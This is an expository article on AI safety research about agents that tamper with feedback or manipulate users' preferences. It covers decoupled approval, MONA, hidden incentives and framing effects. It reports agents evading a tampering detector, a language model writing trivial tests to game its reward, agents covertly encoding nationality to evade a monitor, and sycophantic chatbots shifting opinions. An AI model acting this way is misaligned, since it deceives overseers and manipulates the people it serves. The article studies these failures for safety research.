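| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
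| Trained on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with approval of each action. Agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered with the feedback only when the chance arose on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With the policy-gradient method, it reduced the rate to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering.

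The detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering, stopped 98 per cent of episodes when the researchers tested it on an ordinary agent it had not seen. An agent trained against the detector learned to tamper without setting it off, and did so in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval does not depend on detecting tampering.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that their assumption does not hold exactly in REALab, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of it. But they ran most agents only twice, for about 100 million steps each, and approval came from a program that was more accurate than any person would be. The experiment also had no judge whose preferences could change, so the results show that the method can protect a feedback channel, but are little evidence of how it would work with a person whose tastes the agent can shape.

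### Short-horizon approval

In REALab, approval without decoupling prevented most of the tampering. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by a team at Google DeepMind, develops the approval half of the idea. The agent is myopic, or short-sighted, because it optimizes only for its next reward, while a person or program overseeing it considers the longer-term effects of its actions.

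At step i, an ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …]

while an agent trained with short-horizon approval maximises

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer can see in advance why they would help. It has no reason to carry out a long plan whose benefits only the agent understands, because the early steps of such a plan get no extra reward.

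The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want by taking two or more steps that only work together. *MONA* applies the graphical criterion for control incentives and finds that the agent has an incentive to control the current situation and current rewards, but not later ones. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing by changing a user's tastes today if the change only raised its rewards next week.

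The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of its current action, for example by making a rater believe that a reply will lead to good results. *MONA* names sycophancy as a problem it cannot solve, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step. Chatbot training that rewards single replies already has a short horizon, and the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to exploit their users in conversations of one or two turns.

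### What the experiments found

*MONA* compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both receive the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. Over ten runs, ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward rose, but it did badly on better, hidden tests. The short-horizon agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

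In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always agreed with nationality but agreed with the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Agents with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet they scored higher than should be possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an applicant from one country than for one from another. The short-horizon agents reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality,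 and changing it did not affect their scores.

The third setting was a small grid world where an agent could interfere with a sensor that its reward depended on. The main experiments used exact calculation instead of a neural network, so the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent looked. Agents with a very short horizon and poor approval failed at the task, those with a moderate horizon did it as intended, and those with a long horizon interfered with the sensor. Agents with noisier approval needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good results without interference.

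### What the overseer may look at

The overseer has to judge how useful an action will be without seeing its outcome. If approval depends on the outcome, the agent can earn approval by steering the outcome, which again gives it an incentive to plan over a longer horizon. *MONA* lists six ways to form approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms approval | What can go wrong |
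|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves whatever would help | The agent can only contribute to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Little, if the overseer can see why the action helps |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward and not mention that the agent will earn it by cheating |
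| Finishes the task themselves and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a plan they don't understand |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and scores the result | With a perfect simulator, much the same as ordinary training |
| Watches the real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

*MONA* expects the second way to be right in many cases and uses it for the main results. It also tests a variant in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and that decision determined the approval for the summary. A frozen model cannot deliberately cooperate with the agent, but the agent still learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the mood of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that mood. An agent can therefore learn to influence a reader that does not itself learn, whenever the agent's approval depends on what that reader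 does next.

Liang and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite for sycophancy. They show raters the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before asking for a score, so that pleasant but bad advice loses its appeal. *MONA* argues that foresight, combined with other methods against single-step hacking, will be safer for very capable systems. Which approach works better may depend on whether the advice changes the raters' preferences. Raters can recognise a ruined holiday in hindsight, but this doesn't protect them if the advice has also changed what they want from a holiday, because they will then judge the outcome by their new tastes.

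### Costs and independent tests

Short-horizon approval gives up strategies that no overseer would have approved in advance. *MONA* gives the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would probably not have learned it. The method also requires each step to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it cannot do unacceptable harm. This may be a severe limitation for very capable systems.

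As a compromise, a designer can let the agent optimise rewards over a few steps and add the overseer's approval at the end. In the grid world, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but also made interference with the sensor more likely. *MONA* does not recommend the method for present-day systems, because developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them. It suggests the method could be useful where developers cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them.

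*MONA* appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, but independent tests seem to be scarce. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reworked the grid-world code and reported the original contrast for neural-network agents. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, while short-horizon approval led to reward hacking in 0.0 per cent and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. These figures come from data the original team had released, so they confirm that team's findings but are not from a new training run.

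Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to hacking, and the difference between the two served as approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the result to too little training. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at its task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

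### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers disagree about whether a short horizon protects people. Some advise designers to keep systems short-sighted, while others give examples of one-step systems that gain by influencing their users. An engineer who worked on YouTube's recommendations has suggested that a longer horizon can remove some harmful incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon, any combination of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

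One effect of a short horizon is to limit what the system can do. If changing someone's mind takes N steps, an agent that looks fewer than N steps ahead cannot finish within its horizon, so training never rewards the complete plan. In the earlier example of cooking and political videos, it takes ten angry videos in a row to create a taste for anger, so a horizon of ten videos ends before the new taste produces any clicks.

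Whether the agent gains from influencing the person also depends on the horizon. Ten angry videos get about one click, while ten cooking videos would get three, and the agent can make up the difference only through the higher click rate afterwards. Over 16 videos, ten angry ones followed by six more get 4.6 clicks and cooking gets 4.8. Over 17 videos the figures are 5.2 and 5.1, so at that length the agent gets more clicks by giving the person a taste for anger. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a single action permanently changes a person's preferences and the system scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. If the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, influencing them becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

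The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can make an agent ignore the harm its influence does later. In the earlier clickbait example, the harm is the reader's loss of trust. Suppose that a trusting reader is worth 5 to the site for clickbait and 3 for ordinary news, and a disappointed reader is worth 2 for clickbait and 1 for news. A one-step agent shows clickbait to the trusting reader because 5 is more than 3, and then to the disappointed reader because 2 is more than 1. Over ten visits this earns 5 + 9 × 2 = 23, while ordinary news would have earned 30. An agent that plans all ten visits shows news on the first nine and clickbait on the last, when the loss of trust no longer affects its total, and earns 32. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

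The one-step agent gains from clickbait but not from the reader's loss of trust, which is a side effect. It therefore has an impact incentive on the reader's trust but no instrumental control incentive. Other one-step agents can have a control incentive, like the recommender that made a single choice between two feeds. Shortening the horizon cannot remove that incentive, because there is no later step to cut off. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot rely on the horizon alone and has to weigh the risks of each horizon length for each kind of system.

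### Training that looks further ahead than its designers intended

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a learner designed to optimize only for immediate results can end up optimizing for later ones because of how its designers train and select it. They call an incentive hidden if the learner does not act on it, and found that ordinary changes to the training procedure can lead the learner to start acting on it.

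Their simplest test is a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the present step, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. An agent that cares only about the present should defect every time and earn −½ per step, although constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation stands for giving up reward now for more later, as a recommender does when it shapes a user's tastes to get more clicks in the future. A short-sighted learner passes the test if it keeps defecting.

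Simple short-sighted learners nearly always passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, the procedure from the earlier recommender simulation that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. With this addition, the learners often failed by cooperating, especially in large populations. The reward function had not changed, and each learner still optimized only its immediate reward. But the copying step favored learners with higher current rewards, and those that had cooperated earlier were earning more.

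Some learners failed even without the copying step. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that ignored all future reward kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its last move mostly gets −½ when it defects, because it also defected the step before, and 0 when it cooperates, because it also cooperated the step before. Its estimates therefore credit cooperation with reward that its earlier cooperation produced.

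Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which places the learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to a different copy at every step. Any later benefit from a learner's actions in one copy then goes to the next learner to arrive there. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and copying at every step.

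The remedy did not work in their simulated recommender. Farquhar and colleagues later found that it increased the drift in users' preferences there. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only in networks that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, and less change in weaker networks. A test on a weak system could therefore miss the problem.

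A company can add this kind of selection without changing how it trains its model. For example, it could train a recommender on immediate approval but each month keep the version that brings back the most users. As with path-specific agents, the company could instead choose between versions by their training score, but it would then ignore the monthly figures, which could reveal delayed harm such as lost trust.

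## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

The designs described so far all change how training scores the agent, so that a change in the person no longer adds to the score. But the agent's messages still reach the person and can still change them. In the simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommender picked articles at random. An agent that picks carefully can shift people further, and all in one direction, even if it gains nothing by doing so.

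Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A recommender suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the site as soon as they ignore one. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post 40 per cent of the time, but anyone who does so then clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts bring just under 1, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. If the designer scores each suggestion by the user's original tastes, the panda posts score only 0.66 clicks and the agent shows cats.

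The result depends on how much the original user likes pandas. If 55 per cent of users would click on a first panda post, five panda posts are worth 1.16 clicks when scored by users' original tastes. That is more than the cat posts, so the agent shows pandas, and more than half of its users become panda enthusiasts. The agent's score does not count their new enthusiasm, and it would have chosen the same posts if nobody's tastes could change. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current view of the world, would also radicalise them.

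### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable. A state is stable if it is robust to influence that isn't aimed at it, so side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

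They also draw a parallel with computing, where safety means protection against accidents and security means protection against attackers. A website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work prevents accidental deletion, but it does not stop an intruder, who can type the same words. Path-specific objectives suit states that are safe but not secure in this sense.

It is much harder to show that a state is stable than that it is unstable, since a single case of ordinary behaviour that does harm is enough to show instability. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions damages it, and an agent with no interest in the damage might take that sequence for another reason. Stability therefore depends on what the agent is likely to do, and Farquhar and colleagues call proof of it "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

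The puzzle box may make stability look easier to achieve than it is. Someone fumbling with the box presses it in random places, but a trained agent repeats whatever earns a high score. If the posts that earn the most clicks also change people's tastes, the agent will show those posts to every user who would click on them. Its influence is then a side effect, but as regular as if the agent were trying to change tastes.

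### Impact incentives

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, introduced the impact incentive to cover side effects of this kind. The definition compares the agent with a baseline policy π′, which might be to do nothing or to show something harmless. There is an impact incentive on a variable X if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(X_π, X_π′)] > c

Here X_π is the value of X when the agent follows π, and X_π′ is the value X would have had under the baseline with the same random inputs. The function δ measures the distance between the two values, and c is a threshold that the designer chooses.

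In the panda example, let X be 1 if the user ends up fond of pandas and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline be to show only cats. When 55 per cent of users would click on a first panda post, the agent scored by original tastes makes 55 per cent of them fond of pandas, and the baseline makes none. The average distance from the baseline is 0.55, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.55. There is no instrumental control incentive, because the score does not depend on the new tastes. When only 40 per cent would click, the agent shows cats and the distance is zero.

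Carey also gives a graphical criterion. A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node both lie downstream of the decision. Unlike the criterion for a control incentive, it doesn't require a path that runs through X to the utility. If X is not downstream, it has the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so there is an optimal policy at distance zero. If both are downstream, it is easy to build a model with the incentive. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the arrows copy its choice to both X and the utility. Every optimal policy chooses 1 and sets X to 1, while a baseline that chooses 0 leaves X at 0. (Carey's printed definition restricts X to variables that the decision cannot affect, which contradicts this theorem and is probably a slip.)

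An assistant always meets this criterion. Its messages can affect the person's preferences, and they must also affect its score, or training could not improve them. A path-specific objective removes the effect of messages on preferences only from the model used for scoring, so the messages can still change the person's actual preferences. Short-horizon approval removes the reward from later steps but keeps the approval of the current message. Under decoupled approval, the person scores a message other than the one the agent sent, but the same policy produces both, so the criterion still applies if the choice of policy counts as the decision.

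No graph of a useful assistant can therefore rule out an impact incentive on the user's preferences. A designer could rule it out only by keeping the assistant's messages from the user or by making the score independent of those messages. The graph also can't show how large the influence is, because that depends on how people respond.

### When one variable stands in for another

So far, the agent's influence has been a by-product of content that people would have liked anyway. Armstrong and Gorman argue that an agent can also behave as if it were aiming at the variable the designer removed from its score. They examine the recommender that Carey and others proposed in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020). Its reward comes from a frozen model of the user's original opinions.

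Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game that chooses opponents for its players. They cite a patent for a system that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item decided the match, and buys it. To remove this incentive, the designer treats the player's ranking of the items as delicate. The system must then predict what the player would buy if their ranking had stayed as it was before the match, with everything else as it is after the match.

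This works in one version of the game, which has a plain longsword and a showy, more expensive sword that is exactly as good. A player who loses to either sword learns that swords are useful, but one who loses to the showy sword also comes to overrate it and buys it, so an ordinary system chooses that match. If the system instead scores both matches by the player's original ranking, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword either way. It then no longer gains from the manipulative match, but it is indifferent between the two and might still choose the manipulative one.

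In the other version, the expensive item is a mace. It is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so a player who loses to a mace also starts learning to fight with one. The system needs the third row of this table to score the match, but its data contain only the first two.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's ranking | Weapon the player has learned about | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
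| Longsword | Unchanged | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Favours the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The system could learn that purchases follow the player's ranking. It would then predict a longsword in the third row, and the design would work. But it could also learn that purchases follow what the player knows how to use, which fits the data equally well. The player's knowledge would then act as a proxy for the ranking that the designer removed, so the system would predict that the player buys the mace and would choose the manipulative match, as an ordinary system does.

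This kind of problem can arise even for a single decision, where averages from an experiment were supposed to be enough to calculate a path-specific score. The calculation needs the average result for every pairing of action and delicate state, and here one pairing never occurs. A few unusual players might supply the missing average. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores which weapon is stronger and buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose every player's matches based on this one player's results, and its behaviour would become hard to predict.

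Armstrong and Gorman expect the problem to be common. If a manipulative action raises sales by changing the ranking, anything else that typically follows from the action will also correlate with high sales. Holding the ranking fixed may weaken this correlation but will not usually remove it. They argue this informally, without a proof. The problem is probably worse for preferences than for weapon rankings, because a designer can only estimate what people prefer. The poorer the estimate, the more the system's predictions will rely on other things that correlate with those preferences.

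Carey and others had similarly warned that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. They suggested a click model that treats posts as independent of each other, or one that learns from users who each saw only one post. Holtman replies that posts are not independent in practice, and that using one post per user would work but leave much less data to learn from.

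### Side effects and indirect incentives

Tom Everitt, who helped to develop the theory of incentives, accepted in the comments that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. He maintained that the concept captures, as intended, whether influencing the variable can be a subgoal for the agent. He and his co-authors had changed the term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that calling the influence a side effect understates the danger, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

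The two positions are compatible, since the theorem describes an agent that is optimal for the objective and the mace example describes a system with a faulty prediction. But a system could also choose the mace because of a correct prediction. Players who have started to learn the mace might prefer to buy one, even if they still rank it level with the longsword. The change in ranking would then be a true side effect of a route that the designer allowed. A designer can correct a faulty prediction by collecting data in which knowledge and ranking vary separately, for example by teaching some players to use a mace without a defeat. If the prediction is right, more data would not help, because the objective itself favours the mace.

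Holtman distinguishes direct from indirect incentives. An agent has a direct incentive on a variable if a path to its utility runs through that variable in the model it plans with. Removing the path eliminates the direct incentive but may leave indirect incentives through other paths. He therefore says such designs "suppress" an incentive and avoids saying they remove it.

Holtman also redraws the matchmaking graph, adding an arrow from the player's knowledge to their ranking to make that link explicit. Knowledge then affects purchases directly, which the objective allows, and through the ranking, which the objective excludes. This makes knowledge a recanting witness, so experiments alone cannot determine the path-specific score. He also keeps a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, because a match can raise sales in other ways. For instance, an opponent who steals all of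 a player's possessions forces them to buy replacements.

A designer can also treat knowledge as delicate, and then any other variable that turns out to act as a proxy for the ranking. Holtman thinks this would help and would partly solve the problem of rare combinations. But each added variable makes the system less able to raise sales. He remarks that a simpler way to get the same result is to pick opponents with a random number generator. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to treat everything the person learns from a message as delicate, which would leave the assistant little to do.

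### How stable are people's opinions?

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because they already withstand competing pressures and most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. This argument depends on the influences pointing in different directions, but a widely used assistant could push all its users the same way. Researchers can test whether it does by randomly assigning some people to talk to the assistant and comparing their opinions with everyone else's.

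*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on deliberate persuasion with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and earned bonuses for success, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

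These figures show that political opinions can be manipulated, at least for a short time. They are only indirect evidence about stability, because the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The AI's advantage probably came from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This matters for stability because an ordinary assistant also supplies a lot of information quickly when it answers a policy question. If its choice of information leans one way, it may shift opinions without being told to.

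In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their views without talking to an AI. The researchers told the model to defend one side or the other, or gave it no position. They never told it to persuade.

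| What the researchers told the model | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| To hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| To hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

Opinions in the control group hardly changed, so the shift of 0.37, nearly 4 per cent of the scale, is unlikely to be noise in the answers. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people who were trying to persuade shifted opinions by 4.7 points out of 100. This comparison is rough because the questions and methods differ, but it suggests that an assistant with no instructions to persuade can shift opinions about as much as a person who is trying to.

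The model with no assigned position moved people most if they initially disagreed with it. If it had only agreed with its users, it would have left their opinions unchanged or made them more extreme. A second language model, which coded the transcripts, found sycophancy in 98 per cent of these conversations. Across the whole experiment, sycophancy did not predict how far opinions moved, but this is weak evidence because fewer than one conversation in ten lacked it. Sycophancy did predict how persuasive and how agreeable people found the model, so users' impressions may be a poor guide to how much it has changed them.

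Frantzi and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, which has since been retired, and one topic on which people may feel pressure to give a progressive answer. They measured opinions right after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the change lasted. GPT-4o influenced people without being instructed to, but this doesn't show that it would do so without an incentive, because training on human approval may have given it habits that affect opinions. A direct test of stability would train one assistant with a path-specific objective and another without it, then compare the effects on their users.

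Other evidence suggests that opinions are stable. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a controversial topic with a language model that held an opinion, and their own reported opinions barely changed. Because the study divided participants among three conditions, it could have missed a shift as small as 0.37 on an 11-point scale. Its result is harder to reconcile with the shift of 0.96 that GPT-4o produced when it defended the position it already leaned towards. People may hold some opinions more firmly than others, in which case "political beliefs" is too broad a category to call stable or unstable.

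A model can also learn to persuade from training that has nothing to do with its users' opinions. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of persuasion about harmless topics became more likely to persuade, unprompted, on controversial and harmful ones. Adjusting the models' internal activity towards certain personality traits did not reliably have this effect. The study measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone changed their mind. But it shows that a model with nothing to gain from changing a user's political views may still try to change them.

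Even an exact measurement of the shift would not show whether opinions are stable, because stability requires that side effects are unlikely to be bad. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer good, widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far than arguments for the opposing view. If so, some participants may have changed their minds because they heard better arguments, which many people would call learning. Others would see a widely used product pushing its users towards one side. To decide between these views, a designer needs a ranking of political opinions or a rule for which ways of changing them are acceptable. Designers lack such a ranking for delicate states, so they can measure how far opinions move but cannot say whether the movement is harmful.

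## What happens when every framing changes the decision

People who change their minds after talking to an assistant may have heard better arguments, but that explanation is harder to support when two messages contain the same facts and their readers still decide differently. An assistant that describes a choice has to use some wording, and if each wording leads to a different decision, it cannot avoid influencing the decision. The designs all either compare the agent's influence with a situation where it had none or rely on a judgement it did not shape. When every framing changes the decision, the designer has to choose a framing for that comparison too.

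### The disease problem

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions.

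| Wording | Chose the certain option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (the gain frame) | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (the loss frame) | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by a reference point. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting position, and each further gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain or loss counts as the square root of the number of lives. If the starting position is that everyone dies, the certain option is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 and the gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the certain option looks better. If the starting position is that nobody dies, the certain option costs √400 = 20 and the gamble ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3, so the gamble looks better. The person values lives in the same way in both calculations. (The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and replaces probabilities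 with decision weights.)

Later researchers have confirmed the effect but found it smaller. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes it as a reliable finding reported in hundreds of papers. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, which retested 13 psychological findings in 36 samples, measured an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original experiment.

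The largest test took place in spring 2020, during a real epidemic. Yamada, Ćepulić and colleagues (2021), in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, report that 66.2 per cent chose the certain option in the gain frame and 36.5 per cent in the loss frame, a gap of about 30 points, compared with 50 in the 1981 experiment. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries in the same survey and found an effect size of 0.69. The effect varied between countries and was slightly larger among people under more stress. The survey recruited through social media and nearly three quarters of respondents were women, so the effect size may differ in other groups.

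The effect of framing outside such puzzles is less certain. Rachev and colleagues found no link between the size of the framing effect and how closely people said they followed safety rules, and they suggest that reframing public messages may achieve little. But the survey did not reframe the safety rules themselves, so this is weak evidence about how an assistant's wording could affect the decision it describes.

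### An assistant that has to choose a wording

Suppose that a health official asks an assistant to describe the two programmes, chooses one, and rates the help some time later. The assistant can use the gain frame or the loss frame. The ratings here are invented: officials give 1 if they chose the certain option and 0.6 if they chose the gamble, perhaps because two gambles in three end badly. With the 1981 percentages, the average ratings are

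gain frame: 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.888

loss frame: 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.6 = 0.688

Ordinary training therefore teaches the assistant to use the gain frame. The 2020 percentages give 0.865 and 0.746, and the same choice.

The assistant steers people towards the certain option because they will rate it more highly. Many people would call this good service if the later rating reflects how well the decision turned out, and manipulation if it reflects something else. Definitions of manipulation that depend on deception don't help much here, because both messages are true.

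### Removing preferences or removing the decision

A path-specific objective scores each message as if the delicate state had developed as it would after a default action. Suppose the designer lists the official's preferences, meaning how the official values lives and risk, as delicate. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the frame shifts the reference point but not those values, so setting the preferences to their default leaves the scores at 0.888 and 0.688, and the assistant still uses the gain frame. The assistant has no incentive to change the official's preferences, but it does have an instrumental control incentive on the official's decision, because the score would fall to 0.688 if officials received the gain-framed message but chose as they do in the loss frame.

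The design depends a lot on what the designer means by "preference". Tversky and Kahneman speak of reversals of preference when people's choices reverse. A designer who uses the word that way would list the decision itself as delicate, and would build a different system than a designer who uses the word differently, even if both followed the same written specification.

To remove the decision, the designer has to forecast it without using the message the assistant is considering. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to forecast a delicate state, but two do not fit this case. The designer cannot hold the decision at its present value because the official has not decided yet, and there is no rule for how the decision develops by itself because nobody chooses between two programmes before hearing about them in some form. The third way is a baseline policy, which has to send the official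 a message and therefore has to use a frame.

Both of the assistant's messages score 0.888 if the baseline uses the gain frame and 0.688 if it uses the loss frame. Either way the assistant is indifferent, so something unrelated to the decision will determine which message it sends. Suppose training adds 0.05 for the shorter message, and the loss-framed one happens to be shorter. It then scores higher under either baseline, and the assistant sends it to everyone. Only 22 per cent of officials choose the certain option, compared with 72 per cent under ordinary training, and the average rating they actually give falls from 0.888 to 0.688. Among a million users, half a million would choose differently. The control incentive is gone, but an impact incentive on the decision remains.

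Removing the decision also removes the assistant's reason to help with it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73 per cent of people, and this pair amounts to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 per cent chose, amounts to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the pairs already added up, all of them took the better one. In a similar version with real payments, 60 per cent still took the worse pair.

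An assistant that did the adding up would be helping its user, and nobody is likely to dispute that. But if the designer had removed the decision from the assistant's score, this help would not raise its score.

Tversky and Kahneman observe that in a case like this one the better frame becomes evident once people compare the two, whereas in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference to abandon. A designer might therefore count a decision towards the score only when people who have seen both frames agree on it. That rule would require evidence about each kind of question, and the length of the message would still settle the disease problem.

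### Scoring by recorded preferences

Current-preference evaluation scores outcomes by preferences that the system recorded beforehand, not by the later ratings. Suppose the system recorded them by asking people to choose between the two programmes, and it scores each programme by the share of people who chose it. If it asked in the gain frame, the certain programme scores 0.72 and the gamble 0.28. A gain-framed message then scores 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.597 on average, and a loss-framed message scores 0.22 × 0.72 + 0.78 × 0.28 = 0.377.

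| Frame used to record preferences | Score of the certain option | Score of the gamble | Gain-framed message earns | Loss-framed message earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.597 | 0.377 |
| Loss | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.377 | 0.657 |
| Half of the people in each | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.487 | 0.517 |

The assistant ends up using whichever frame the designer used to ask the question. People who were asked in the gain frame get gain-framed messages and mostly choose the certain option, which seems to confirm that they preferred it.

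Asking half the people in each frame does not produce a neutral record. The gain-framed message scores higher than the loss-framed one by 0.5 × (score of the certain option − score of the gamble), where 0.5 is the 50-point gap between the frames. It therefore scores higher whenever more than half the people chose the certain option when the system asked. The 1981 percentages average 47 per cent, so the assistant uses the loss frame with everyone. The 2020 percentages average 51.4 per cent, so it uses the gain frame with everyone. The wording that every user reads would then depend on which experiment the designer relied on.

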